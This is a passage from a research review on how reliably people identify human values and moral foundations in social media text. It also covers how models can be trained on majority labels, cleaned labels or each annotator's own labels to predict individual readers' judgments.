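Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure makes people seem to agree less than they do. Most ratings are 0, so a small change in one rating can move a value far up or down the ranking. Suppose one reader gives a post 1 for caring, another gives it 1 for humility, and each gives 0 to the other eighteen values. They agree that seventeen of the nineteen values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If both rate everything 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the average. The researchers therefore use the correlations to compare people with models, not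 as absolute measures of quality.

Still, readers can easily agree that a post about a cat has nothing to do with dominance. The same study reports a typical gap of 1.11 points, on the seven-point scale, between a reader's rating and the average of the post's other readers. That gap is about as large as the typical rating on posts that GPT-4o had not picked out for a given value, where the average rating for that value was only between 0.2 and 1.3.

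### Which values readers dispute

One post in the study said that not every disability is visible. All its readers agreed that it showed concern for people's welfare and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took it as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at someone.

In another post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader saw dependability and caring, explaining that "it's important to thank those who inspire us". Another saw achievement, because the post "is about his success". They noticed different parts of the story, and either might have accepted the other's label if shown it.

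Readers' ratings were furthest apart on caring and humility (1.62 points each) and dependability (1.51), and closest on personal security (0.41), dominance (0.65) and resources (0.69). The figure for personal security is low mostly because readers rarely marked it, and ratings that are nearly all 0 can't differ much on average. Personal security had an average rating of 0.21 on posts that GPT-4o hadn't picked out for it. If readers had scattered their few marks for it over the posts at random, the average distance between them would have been a little under twice the average rating, or about 0.4, which is roughly what the study found. So readers may hardly agree at all about where personal security appears.

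Preservation of nature is a better example of a value that people recognise. Human readers gave it an average of 3.08 on the posts that GPT-4o had picked out for it and 0.47 on the others. For humility the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference small enough to be chance. The readers apparently understood humility differently from how GPT-4o applied it, and they also disagreed among themselves. Humility was also the value that Schwartz's questionnaire measured least consistently, so some of the disagreement may come from a loose definition, which could be improved, rather than from differences in outlook between readers.

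### Agreement on moral foundations

Researchers who use moral foundations theory have mostly relied on small teams of trained students, and they also find low agreement. Hoover and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa separately for tweets on seven topics, such as the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. The table gives the median of the seven kappas for each virtue and vice, with the range in brackets. A negative kappa means that readers agreed less often than they would by chance.

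| Foundation | Virtue | Vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care and harm | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.44) | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.46) |
| Fairness and cheating | 0.33 (0.03 to 0.53) | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| Loyalty and betrayal | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.64) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.36) |
| Authority and subversion | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.54) | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.53) |
| Purity and degradation | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.28) | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.28) |

The annotators agreed most on care and fairness, the two foundations they rated highest in their own questionnaires. This may be because people more consistently recognize the values that matter to them, but these labels were also among the more common ones, and kappa tends to be low when a label is rare.

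Agreement depended on the topic at least as much as on the moral foundation, so no single number can describe how well people agree about authority. Kappa for authority was 0.54 on tweets about Black Lives Matter and −0.10 on a collection of hate speech and offensive language, where about nine in ten tweets had no moral label.

Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, so Hoover and colleagues also report an adjusted version that assumes two readers would agree by chance half the time. They call agreement on this version reasonably high. For purity in tweets about All Lives Matter, kappa is 0.20 and the adjusted figure is 0.91, which means that two readers gave the same answer about 95% of the time. But fewer than 2% of those tweets ended up with the label, so nearly all of this is agreement that purity was absent. The lower figure is the better guide for an agent searching someone's messages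 for purity, because the agent needs readers who agree on when it is present.

Hoover and colleagues also asked some annotators to pick the main foundation in a text. The annotators agreed well enough on whether a foundation was present but far less on which one dominated, so the researchers recommend recording only presence or absence. This is discouraging for anyone estimating priorities. The majority labels can also be fragile. In the election tweets, 61% of the majority labels decided by an even number of annotators had exactly half the votes.

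Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, repeated the exercise on 16,123 Reddit comments, with fairness split into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). They too describe their kappas as low and the adjusted figures as medium to high. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept five, partly because those five agreed well with the others, which should have raised agreement. Annotators also recorded their confidence, which could help separate disputes between people who were sure from those between people who were guessing.

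The highest figures come from China, where Cao and colleagues report kappas for Weibo posts of 0.92 on animal protection, 0.87 on volunteers, and 0.45 on people's livelihoods. Posts about animal protection often express care plainly, which must make agreement easier. The annotators also discussed disputed posts, which may have raised the figures. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Chinese readers agree more about values than American readers do.

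### What training changes

Weber and colleagues found that extra training barely affected agreement among student coders who read political news from four major outlets. Three research assistants had an hour of online training and then weekly one-hour meetings for two academic quarters. Nineteen honours students trained for about two and a half hours a week for a year. More than 220 other students had only the hour of online training and took part for course credit.

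Agreement was rather low overall. Students were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the honours students had the incentive of presenting their results at a conference. That incentive should have increased their agreement, so if anything it biased the comparison in favour of training.

These results contrast with those of earlier studies, which reported reliabilities from 0.73 to 1.00. Weber and colleagues suspect that such figures are inflated at the expense of validity. Some also reflect small samples. In one study of 30 children's television programmes, two coders had a Krippendorff's alpha of 1.00 for fairness and loyalty but 0 for authority and purity, where at least one coder had marked every unit "absent".

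In an account published by UC Santa Barbara, René Weber argues that too much training can even be counterproductive, because moral intuitions are fast and largely unconscious, while training pushes coders towards deliberate choices. His team instead gave a large crowd brief instructions and asked for spontaneous responses, which produced acceptable agreement. However, this may change what the labels measure, because a gut reaction to a news story shows how its events strike the reader morally, which may not be what the writer conveyed.

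Epstein and colleagues' participants also disagreed after practising on clear cases, so training in what the values mean doesn't remove all disagreement. This doesn't conflict with the hate speech experiment described earlier, because that experiment's detailed guidelines settled many cases in advance.

### Readers' own values

Epstein and colleagues tested whether people find in a text the values they hold themselves. They used regressions to predict readers' ratings for each value from the readers' own values, age, party and other characteristics. For eight of the nineteen values, how much a reader held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, and both kinds of security. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such link across the nineteen values.

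Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Alternatively, some people may give high ratings to everything, including themselves and the posts. That habit should have produced links between self-ratings and post ratings for most of the nineteen values, but eleven showed none.

Projection leaves a lot of the disagreement unexplained. Caring, humility and dependability, the values with the largest gaps between readers, aren't among the eight that showed projection. Disagreement over whether a post expresses caring doesn't seem to come mainly from how much readers value caring themselves. Politics also had some influence, with Republicans more likely to see hedonism, self-direction, stimulation, humility and nature in a post. Age made almost no difference.

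In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) gave a moral foundations questionnaire to 57 students, activists and researchers, who then labelled 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities facing public condemnation, or "cancelling". For each comment, annotators judged whether the writer was attacking the celebrity, defending them or neutral, and then rated how unacceptable they personally found the comment. These are not value labels, but annotators agreed more on the writer's stance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50) than on how unacceptable the comment was (0.22).

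Most of the agreement figures for moral foundations are closer to 0.22 than to 0.50, even though labelling values looks like the first kind of task, since people are asked what a text conveys. They may be answering partly from their own reactions to it.

Lo and colleagues sorted their annotators into two groups by moral profile. The smaller group, with 16 people, cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups gave comments about the six celebrities the same average unacceptability rating, 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, and differed only on particular celebrities. The smaller group saw attacks in 21% of comments about J.K. Rowling, compared with 13% for the larger group, and a defence in 61% of comments about Andrew Tate, compared with 71%. Annotators were identifying the commenter's stance in these cases, so moral outlook seems to have affected how they read the text as well as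 how they judged it.

I would expect these differences to shrink in a stricter analysis.

The tests pool all the labels in a group, but each annotator supplied about 35 labels for every celebrity, so a few unusual annotators among the 16 could produce a difference that looks statistically significant. The annotators also read different samples of comments. Together with Epstein and colleagues' regressions, the evidence supports a link between readers' own values and the values they see in a text, but only for some values and subjects.

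### Predicting one reader's labels

If readers differ in lasting ways, someone who knows how a person labelled a few posts should be able to predict how they will label others. Epstein and colleagues' personalised model relies on this. They built it in five steps:

1. In a pre-study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all nineteen values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value.
2. For each combination, the researchers subtracted the group's average rating. What remained was how far each person departed from the group.
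3. They applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds a few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Each pattern here is a typical way of departing from the group. The first 25 accounted for 86% of the variation.
4. From each pattern they took the combination with the most extreme weight and turned it into a question. One asks how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism, and another how far a story about a couple reunited with their missing cat reflects stimulation.
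5. All 1,079 participants in the main study answered the 25 questions. For each value, the researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees (500 in this case). It predicts a reader's rating of a post from that reader's 25 answers and the ratings that the further-trained GPT-4o gives the post.

The 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because 50 patterns would account for all the variation among 51 people. The questions also leave out several values, including humility.

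Training GPT-4o on averaged ratings of the 600 posts that readers agreed about most raised its correlation with readers from 0.165 to 0.294. A personalised model built on this one reached 0.334. Learning what readers have in common therefore raised the correlation about three times as much as adding what distinguishes them.

Even the smaller gain may not all come from personalisation. The forests were trained on individual ratings of about 3,000 posts, far more than the 600 used to train GPT-4o, and could have improved on its predictions without any information about the reader. Training the same forests without the 25 answers would show how much the answers contribute. The forests changed GPT-4o's ratings most for humility, although none of the 25 questions is about it. Answers about other values may indicate how someone understands humility, or the forests may just have corrected a general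 error in GPT-4o's ratings.

The researchers also tested the model on new posts, but with the same readers whose labels for other posts had been used to train it. Twenty-five answers are almost enough to identify a reader, so the forests could in principle have learned the habits of particular participants. A personal agent meeting a new user would have that user's answers but none of their labels.

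Despite these doubts, the forests did use the calibration answers, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from differences between readers. If it came only from carelessness, a reader's answers on some posts wouldn't help predict their labels on others. But readers gave all their answers in about an hour, so these differences could reflect a person's mood or reading of the instructions, either of which can easily last that long.

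### The same reader twice

Researchers rarely ask the same people to label the same texts again later. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment. Sixteen people labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen texts that the original datasets' annotators disagreed about.

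| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Two people disagreed on about 33% of the labels, and one person disagreed with their own earlier labels on about 26%. The two figures would be equal if all disagreement came from random error, and the second would be zero if it all came from lasting differences between people. This suggests that most of the disagreement was random error and perhaps a quarter reflected lasting differences.

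*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023) also found that people who relabelled hate speech agreed with themselves much less than researchers usually assume. Abercrombie and colleagues put the figure at 74.5%, almost identical to their own.

Careful readers can be inconsistent too, since someone who sees two good answers but may give only one could choose differently each time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate such ambiguity from real differences of perspective by comparing people's agreement with each other and with themselves. They reasoned that a text is subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they do both. Two researchers then classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications didn't explain the agreement figures, and the two researchers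 hardly agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

None of the four tasks involved values, and only 16 people took part. The gap between readers' agreement with themselves and their agreement with one another was unexpectedly widest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider an objective question. So we can't safely guess how consistently readers would label values from how subjective values seem. Epstein and colleagues could measure this by inviting some of their participants back to rate the same 30 posts. If those readers contradicted themselves nearly as often as they contradicted one another, much of the low agreement on values would come from individual readers' inconsistency, and a system that faithfully reproduced a person's labels would also reproduce a lot of random variation.

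### What readers' labels leave out about the writer

All these studies measure readers' judgments, and none asked the writers what they valued. The football player who thanked his teacher may care deeply about the people who helped him, or a publicist may have suggested the post. We couldn't tell which from the fact that six readers all chose caring.

Epstein and colleagues' study widens this gap by instructing readers to count a value as relevant whether the post supported or opposed it. A post praising family customs and a post mocking them can therefore both score 6 for tradition. That makes sense for describing what a feed is about, but an agent that treated the scores as its user's priorities would conclude that someone who consistently rejects tradition values it highly. Hoover and colleagues avoid part of this problem by labelling virtues and vices separately, although someone who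 writes about betrayal may be condemning it or confessing to it.

Even when readers agree little on single posts, their average rating over hundreds of messages can be a good estimate of a person's values, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Errors that readers share remain in the average. If most readers overlook caring unless a writer names it, they will agree on a low score for someone who shows it only in practical arrangements, even after reading a thousand messages.

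## Training on one label per text or on each reader's labels

A model trained on readers' labels learns the errors those readers share. What it learns from their disagreements depends on how researchers use the labels. Researchers can keep only the majority label, drop texts that readers label differently, record the share of readers who chose each label, or train the model to predict each reader's labels separately.

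### One split vote under four treatments

Suppose four readers check this invented post for fairness:

> From today the whole crew splits the tips evenly, new starters included.

Ana, Ben and Chidi mark fairness. Dina doesn't, because to her it is only news about how a restaurant pays its staff.

Researchers usually train a classifier to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the training data. The loss is 0.01 if the model gave that label 99%, 0.69 if it gave 50% and 4.61 if it gave 1%, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The table shows which prediction would minimise the loss on this one post.

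| Treatment | Training data for this post | Best prediction for "fairness" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label: fairness | 100% |
| Dropping disputed texts | None | Any; the post has no effect |
| Distribution over labels | 75% fairness, 25% not | 75% |
| Separate output per annotator | Four labels with names | 100% for Ana, Ben and Chidi; 0% for Dina |

For the distribution, the loss at a predicted probability p is −0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p). It is lowest at p = 0.75, where 0.75/p = 0.25/(1 − p). The loss there is 0.56, compared with 1.16 at p = 0.99. Giving the model all four labels without the readers' names has the same effect, because the four losses add up to four times this formula.

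A real model shares its parameters across thousands of texts, so it won't match these targets exactly, but training moves it towards them. After a majority vote, this post gets the same label as one on which all four readers agreed. If researchers drop the post from training, the model could in principle predict anything for it, but a model trained only on unanimous labels will probably be confident about this post too. The distribution of labels preserves how many readers dissented but not who they were, so a dataset in which Dina always dissents looks the same as one in which the four take turns dissenting. A separate output for each reader preserves both, but the model has no output for a fifth reader.

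The majority vote discards Dina's label. She may have misread the post, but if she consistently thinks of fairness as a matter for courts and referees, her label was evidence of how she reads. The loss formula is the same in both cases, so researchers have to decide which is more likely when they choose between training on the majority label and training on each reader's labels.

### The case for cleaning

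Dropping disputed texts makes sense for testing whether a model knows what nearly everyone agrees on. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built the ETHICS dataset for this purpose in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday moral judgment. Crowd workers relabelled the examples, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. For longer stories, they used a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

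Hendrycks and colleagues did keep some disputed items, in a separate set of about 1,000 stories on which users had split nearly evenly. They measured the chance that a model would be less certain about a randomly chosen story from this set than about a randomly chosen clear one (the AUROC). Guessing gives 50%, and the three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. These were small models from 2019 and 2020, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. But the models had also trained on examples chosen for agreement, which would have taught them little about when to be unsure.

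Ten crowd workers in India later relabelled the short everyday examples, and their majority label matched the original for 93.9% of them. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. We would expect agreement this high on examples that researchers selected because people agreed on them.

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) tries to remove the noisiest parts of existing datasets. One of its methods ranks texts by the entropy of their labels, which is 0 when all readers agree and grows as the labels spread out. For the post about tips, the entropy is 0.56, the same as the lowest possible loss in the example above, because the lowest cross-entropy for a distribution always equals its entropy. Dropping high-entropy texts therefore removes the texts on which any single prediction for all readers must have a high loss.

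The other method judges individual labels. A language model turns each text into a point, so that similar texts lie close together. For each label on a text, a is the text's average distance to other texts with that label, and b is its average distance to texts with the nearest different label. The silhouette coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the coefficient is −0.33, so the text is more like those with a different label. The researchers removed the labels with the lowest coefficients and kept any other labels on the same text.

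They then fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on the remaining data and compared it with models trained after removing the same amount of data at random. Removing outlying labels raised scores on all three datasets (tweets, news articles and Reddit comments). Removing high-entropy texts helped on the tweets, made little difference on the Reddit comments and didn't help on the news articles.

The scores measured how well the model predicted the majority vote. The researchers filtered out disputed texts before splitting the data, so they removed them from the test set as well as the training set. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of undisputed texts right and 50% of disputed ones, and 30% of texts are disputed. Its accuracy is 71%, but removing the disputed texts from the test set raises it to 80% with no change to the classifier. The comparison with random removal doesn't rule out this effect,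 because random removal leaves the test as hard as before.

An easier test may not fully explain the results. Entropy filtering failed on the news articles, but each annotator there had looked for only one assigned foundation, so many passages had a single label and an entropy of 0 whether or not people would have disagreed about them. The result for outlying labels has a different weakness. If one language model flags a label as out of place, another will probably predict it poorly, so removing such labels should raise scores even when the labels are sincere. Researchers could measure how much cleaning helps by cleaning only the training set and testing on the full test set.

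Cleaning can remove real errors. In the experiment where people labelled the same texts two weeks apart, they contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the labels. The noise audit gives the example of a tweet reading "no justice, no peace", which someone labelled as degradation. But the audit also counts a tweet by someone delighted at the arrest of six police officers as noisy, and the researchers argue that its labels depend on whether readers support the police. High entropy therefore can't be used to tell a mistake from a political disagreement. The researchers ask dataset builders to publish individual labels, and suggest that later models should give predictions for people with different beliefs.

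### A layer for each annotator

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained such a model on the tweets that Hoover and colleagues collected. They counted 23 annotators in the data, although Hoover and colleagues described 13. For each moral foundation, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether a particular annotator would label a tweet with the foundation's virtue, its vice or neither ("absent").

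All their models start with BERT, a small and fairly old language model that turns a tweet into a list of 768 numbers, h. The baseline converts h into three scores, one per class, and then into probabilities with a function called softmax. Its input doesn't identify the reader, so it predicts the same label for everyone. For the post about tips, that prediction can match at most three of the four readers' labels.

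Ren and colleagues added annotators in two ways:

- **A bias per annotator:** scores = Wh + b + B_j. W and b are the same for everyone, and B_j is a set of three numbers for annotator j. With 23 annotators this adds only 69 numbers. A penalty during training keeps the average bias across annotators close to zero.
- **A linear map per annotator:** scores = W_j z + b_j. Here z is a summary of the tweet in 256 numbers, and each annotator has their own 3 × 256 table of weights, W_j, and three constants, b_j. That makes 771 numbers per person.

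Suppose the shared scores for the post about tips are 1 for fairness, −3 for cheating and 0 for absent. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives fairness 72% and absent 27%. If Dina's bias is −1 for fairness and +1 for absent, her scores become 0, −3 and 1, which gives fairness 27% and absent 72%.

The researchers split the data by tweet, so they tested every model on tweets it hadn't seen, labeled by the same annotators who labeled the training tweets. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for virtue, vice and absent, multiplied by 100.

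| Model | Authority | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Purity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator layer | 57.3 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| Bias per annotator | 64.6 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Linear map per annotator | 71.3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the virtues and vices, since the baseline already scored above 90 on "absent" for every foundation. The virtue of purity improved most, from 33.5 to 60.0. Ren and colleagues say that authority, loyalty and purity, which people endorse less widely than care and fairness, gained more from the annotator layer. The difference is clear for authority and purity, but loyalty gained 7.9 points against 7.7 for care.

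Disagreement among these annotators is therefore partly predictable, and a model that treats it all as noise loses information. It is less clear what the annotator layer has learned about the annotators.

### Labelling habit or moral outlook

An annotator's bias has the same effect on every tweet. Dina's bias makes "absent" about seven times as likely relative to fairness, whether the tweet is about tips or a murder trial. So the bias model ranks tweets from most to least likely to express fairness (relative to "absent") in the same order for every annotator. It can learn only how readily each person uses each label. Two students with the same moral outlook would get different biases if one was cautious and the other ticked boxes freely.

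Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned biases with a count of how often each annotator used each label, relative to everyone else. The count did about as well. They argue that the learned biases still contain more than label frequencies, because the two sets of numbers differ in size. But if that difference doesn't improve predictions, there is little reason to interpret it as moral perspective. Most or all of the first 4.2 points probably come from annotators' habits of using some labels more than others.

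Annotators' labelling habits can come from their outlook, and some of the biases were specific to one moral foundation. Two annotators who labelled similar tweets both favoured "harm" over "care", but one was reluctant to mark fairness and the other was eager to mark it. General caution can't explain that difference, but different understandings of the definition could.

The linear map's further 6.0 points are better evidence that annotators differ in how they read. Unlike a bias, it can learn that Dina sees fairness in tweets about trials but not in tweets about wages. Still, part of its advantage may come from labelling habits that vary with the subject. Suppose an annotator labelled the hurricane tweets carefully in the first month and rushed through the election tweets in the last. A linear map could learn the difference from the tweets' vocabulary and would predict her labels better,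 even though the difference came from fatigue rather than her moral perspective.

Comparing each annotator's learned numbers with their answers to a moral questionnaire could settle whether the numbers reflect the annotator's values. Hoover and colleagues collected those answers, but Ren and colleagues didn't have access to them. For now, I think the 10.2-point gain is good evidence that annotators differ in stable ways, but weak evidence that their values differ.

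### Predicting where readers will disagree

A model that predicts each reader's labels well should also predict which texts readers will label differently. Homayounirad and colleagues tested this on the arguments in ValueEval'23, using the eight most common values and the four annotators whose labeled arguments overlapped most. They called an argument disputed for a given value if at least one of the four differed from the rest.

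One approach was to predict each annotator's labels and report a dispute wherever the predictions differed. The researchers built three versions: a separate model for each annotator, a shared model with a separate output for each, and a single model that received the annotator's ID along with the text. The other approach was to train a model to predict directly, as a yes or no, whether people would dispute the value.

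| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, separate models (BERT) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Inferred, separate outputs (BERT) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Inferred, annotator ID (BERT) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Inferred, annotator ID (Llama) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Direct (BERT) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Direct (Llama) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

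On these figures, inferring disputes from annotator models is worse than tossing a coin. Errors add up across the models. Suppose each of four models predicts its annotator correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. When all four annotators give an argument the same label, all four models will be right only 52% of the time, so they will report a false dispute on nearly half of such arguments. In the experiment, the annotator models also missed most of the real disputes.

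But "worse than chance" is probably too harsh. The precision of random guessing equals the share of items that are disputed, so the random baseline's precision of 0.53 means about half of them were. That fits the data for the direct method, which Homayounirad and colleagues balanced by adding paraphrases of the rarer class. They couldn't balance the data for the inferred methods this way, because changing the balance for one value would have changed it for the others. If only a quarter of the arguments are disputed, a coin toss has an F1 of 0.33, and the best inferred method is about as good as chance. The inferred methods also scored higher on values with more disputes, as a coin toss would.

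This is still a poor result, and it limits what we can conclude from the annotator layer. Ren and colleagues scored their model on each label separately, and a model can score well that way while being wrong about where annotators disagree. They also had far more data, averaging about 5,000 tweets per annotator.

The direct method doesn't show who would disagree or why. It may also partly predict which arguments annotators mislabel by accident, because one dissenting label is enough to make an argument count as disputed. For a personal agent, a warning that readers would disagree may still be enough. If the agent predicts that people would read Marta's message about her solar panels differently, it can ask her what she meant before it picks an electricity contract. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest a similar use in public consultations, where moderators could ask participants to explain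 arguments that others are likely to misread.

### Using a reader's other annotations

Someone who sees anger in a text where others see concern may also find different values in it. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tested whether a person's judgments of sentiment, emotion, argument and topic help a language model predict which values that person will see. Five computer science students labelled 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy for all four and for values. They agreed fairly well on the topics (Fleiss' kappa of 0.51) but hardly better than chance on the values (0.01).

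The researchers gave the comments to a small version of Llama 3.1 and asked it which values each student would mark. The average F1 was 0.217 with no information about the student and about 0.24 when the prompt included the student's four other annotations of the comment. Adding the student's annotations of nine similar comments raised the average to about 0.35. Every student's score improved, and the best reached 0.444. When prompts used only one kind of annotation, such as emotion, F1 stayed between about 0.22 and 0.25, even with the nine extra comments.

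Dobrinoiu and colleagues conclude that the four kinds of annotation work together. The extra comments also came with the student's own value labels, so the model could have copied which values that student tends to mark. Copying can't explain the whole gain, because prompts with one kind of annotation also included those labels and did little better than the baseline. A prompt with value labels alone would show how much they contribute, and one with another student's annotations would show whether the gain depends on information about that particular student. The best average is also likely to be somewhat inflated by chance, since it was picked from 20 kinds of prompt tested on only 50 comments.

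To predict which values a reader sees in a comment, the method requires that reader to first mark the comment's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic. This would be awkward in practice, since asking the reader about the values directly would be quicker.

The student with the highest score was also the most familiar with value theory. The researchers worry that people with more systematic views would get better service from personalised systems. This is speculative with only five students, but worth checking in a larger study.

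### Grouping labels by the value behind them

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels instead of people. Their system, MC-STL, can cluster the reasons annotators wrote for their labels, assign each label to one or more of Schwartz's ten values, or group labels by facts about the annotator, such as age and country. With the first two methods, one person's labels can fall into different groups on different texts, so these methods don't assume that anyone has a single fixed outlook.

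Each group k has its own list of numbers, v_k, which the model learns during training. To predict a label, the model adds the average v_k of the label's groups to the numbers that represent the text. The training loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for any group whose average prediction differs from its actual share of labels.

The penalty is meant to improve calibration. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be positive, and Parappan and Henao want this to hold within every group. A majority-vote model that gives the post about tips 100% for fairness, when a quarter of readers disagree, is overconfident. They measure calibration with a slope that is 1 when calibration is perfect and lower when a model is overconfident. On judgments about duties in everyday situations, a model trained on majority labels had a slope of 0.56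 and an AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.69, while MC-STL had a slope of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.78.

A more demanding test used DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 60 people each rated for safety. Here the groups were demographic.

| Training on DICES | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Separate output per annotator, averaged | 0.70 | 1.11 |
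| Random groups | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| MC-STL without the group penalty | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| MC-STL | 0.76 | 1.02 |

Random groups did much worse than real ones, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more parameters. Most of the gain in AUROC came from the groups, and the penalty mainly fixed the calibration. The comparison with separate outputs is weaker evidence than it seems, because MC-STL used the rater's group memberships, while the researchers averaged the separate outputs into one prediction for everyone.

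Parappan and Henao also report that grouping by value removes between 85% and 99% of the disagreement in the data on everyday situations. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a group with only one label for a situation can't contain any disagreement about it. Dividing the labels more finely will therefore always appear to resolve disagreement.

The larger difficulty is that MC-STL needs the relevant value as an input. In one of the paper's examples, people judge whether to wake a boyfriend who has slept too long. The label based on care is in favor of waking him, and the one based on dignity and autonomy is against it. Giving a model autonomy as the reason therefore gives it most of the answer. MC-STL could help an agent that already has Marta's values predict her verdict on an electricity contract, but the agent can't use it to find out what her values are.

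### Readers and texts the model hasn't met

Annotators often label different texts, which makes the annotators hard to compare. In the Twitter data, each person labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. If one annotator marks purity in 5% of hurricane tweets and another marks it in 15% of election tweets, the second may be more inclined to see purity, or the election tweets may contain more of it. A shared language model helps by recognising similar tweets, but it can't completely separate differences between annotators from differences between the tweets they labelled.

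Ren and colleagues had this problem when they used all 23 linear maps to label every tweet and averaged the results. The combined predictions matched aggregated labels less well than the baseline's did. They attribute this partly to applying annotators' maps to topics those annotators never labelled. An agent would face the same problem if it learned how its user reads work emails and then had to interpret a message from the user's sister.

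A new user is even harder to model because the agent has none of their labels. The bias model can sensibly default to a bias of zero, which represents the average annotator, but this gives up personalisation. To do better, the agent needs labels from the user. A few dozen might be enough to fit a bias, which has only three numbers per foundation, but a linear map has 771 and would need far more. Epstein and colleagues try to limit the burden on the user by asking 25 calibration questions.

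A model that perfectly predicted how Marta labels other people's posts would still be only a partial guide to her own values, because the study of X posts found a link between readers' labels and their own values for some values but not others.

An agent could also ask a general-purpose model how people would read a text, without collecting any labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. It compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they respond and which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The models had from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

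Asking a model directly what percentage of annotators would say yes worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. The repeated answers were better only at predicting the majority's label.

The reasoning models did poorly on texts where between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. Without examples in the prompt, their estimates of the percentage were off by about 25 points on average. Chat models were off by 21 points when prompted to reason step by step and by 26 otherwise. So reasoning seems to help, and the reasoning models' training on checkable answers may hurt. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

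None of these averages is good, since always answering 50% on texts this evenly split would be off by at most 17 points. Small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of human labels did better on most of the datasets. On helpfulness, though, their predictions barely correlated with how much people disagreed, apparently because the models had learned to give middling answers to everything.

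The researchers read 40 examples on which a reasoning model and a chat model differed. The reasoning model's answers usually relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model's answers took people's different backgrounds into account. We would expect training on questions with one right answer to produce the reasoning model's mistake. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none of the tasks involved values, so someone would need to repeat the test with current models and texts like Marta's.

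## Checking estimates against what people say about themselves

Marta's own answers to a questionnaire can be used to check whether a system has estimated her values correctly, which readers' labels can't show. Researchers have compared people's writing with such answers since at least 2014 and have usually found only a weak or moderate match.

### Counting words

Early systems counted words. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people described everything they had done in the past week and filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire on which people rate values directly.

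Software then grouped words that tended to appear in the same essays into 16 themes. "God", "Bible" and "church" belonged to one theme, and "respect", "kind" and "compassion" belonged to another, empathy. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it, so four empathy words in a 100-word essay gave a score of 4%.

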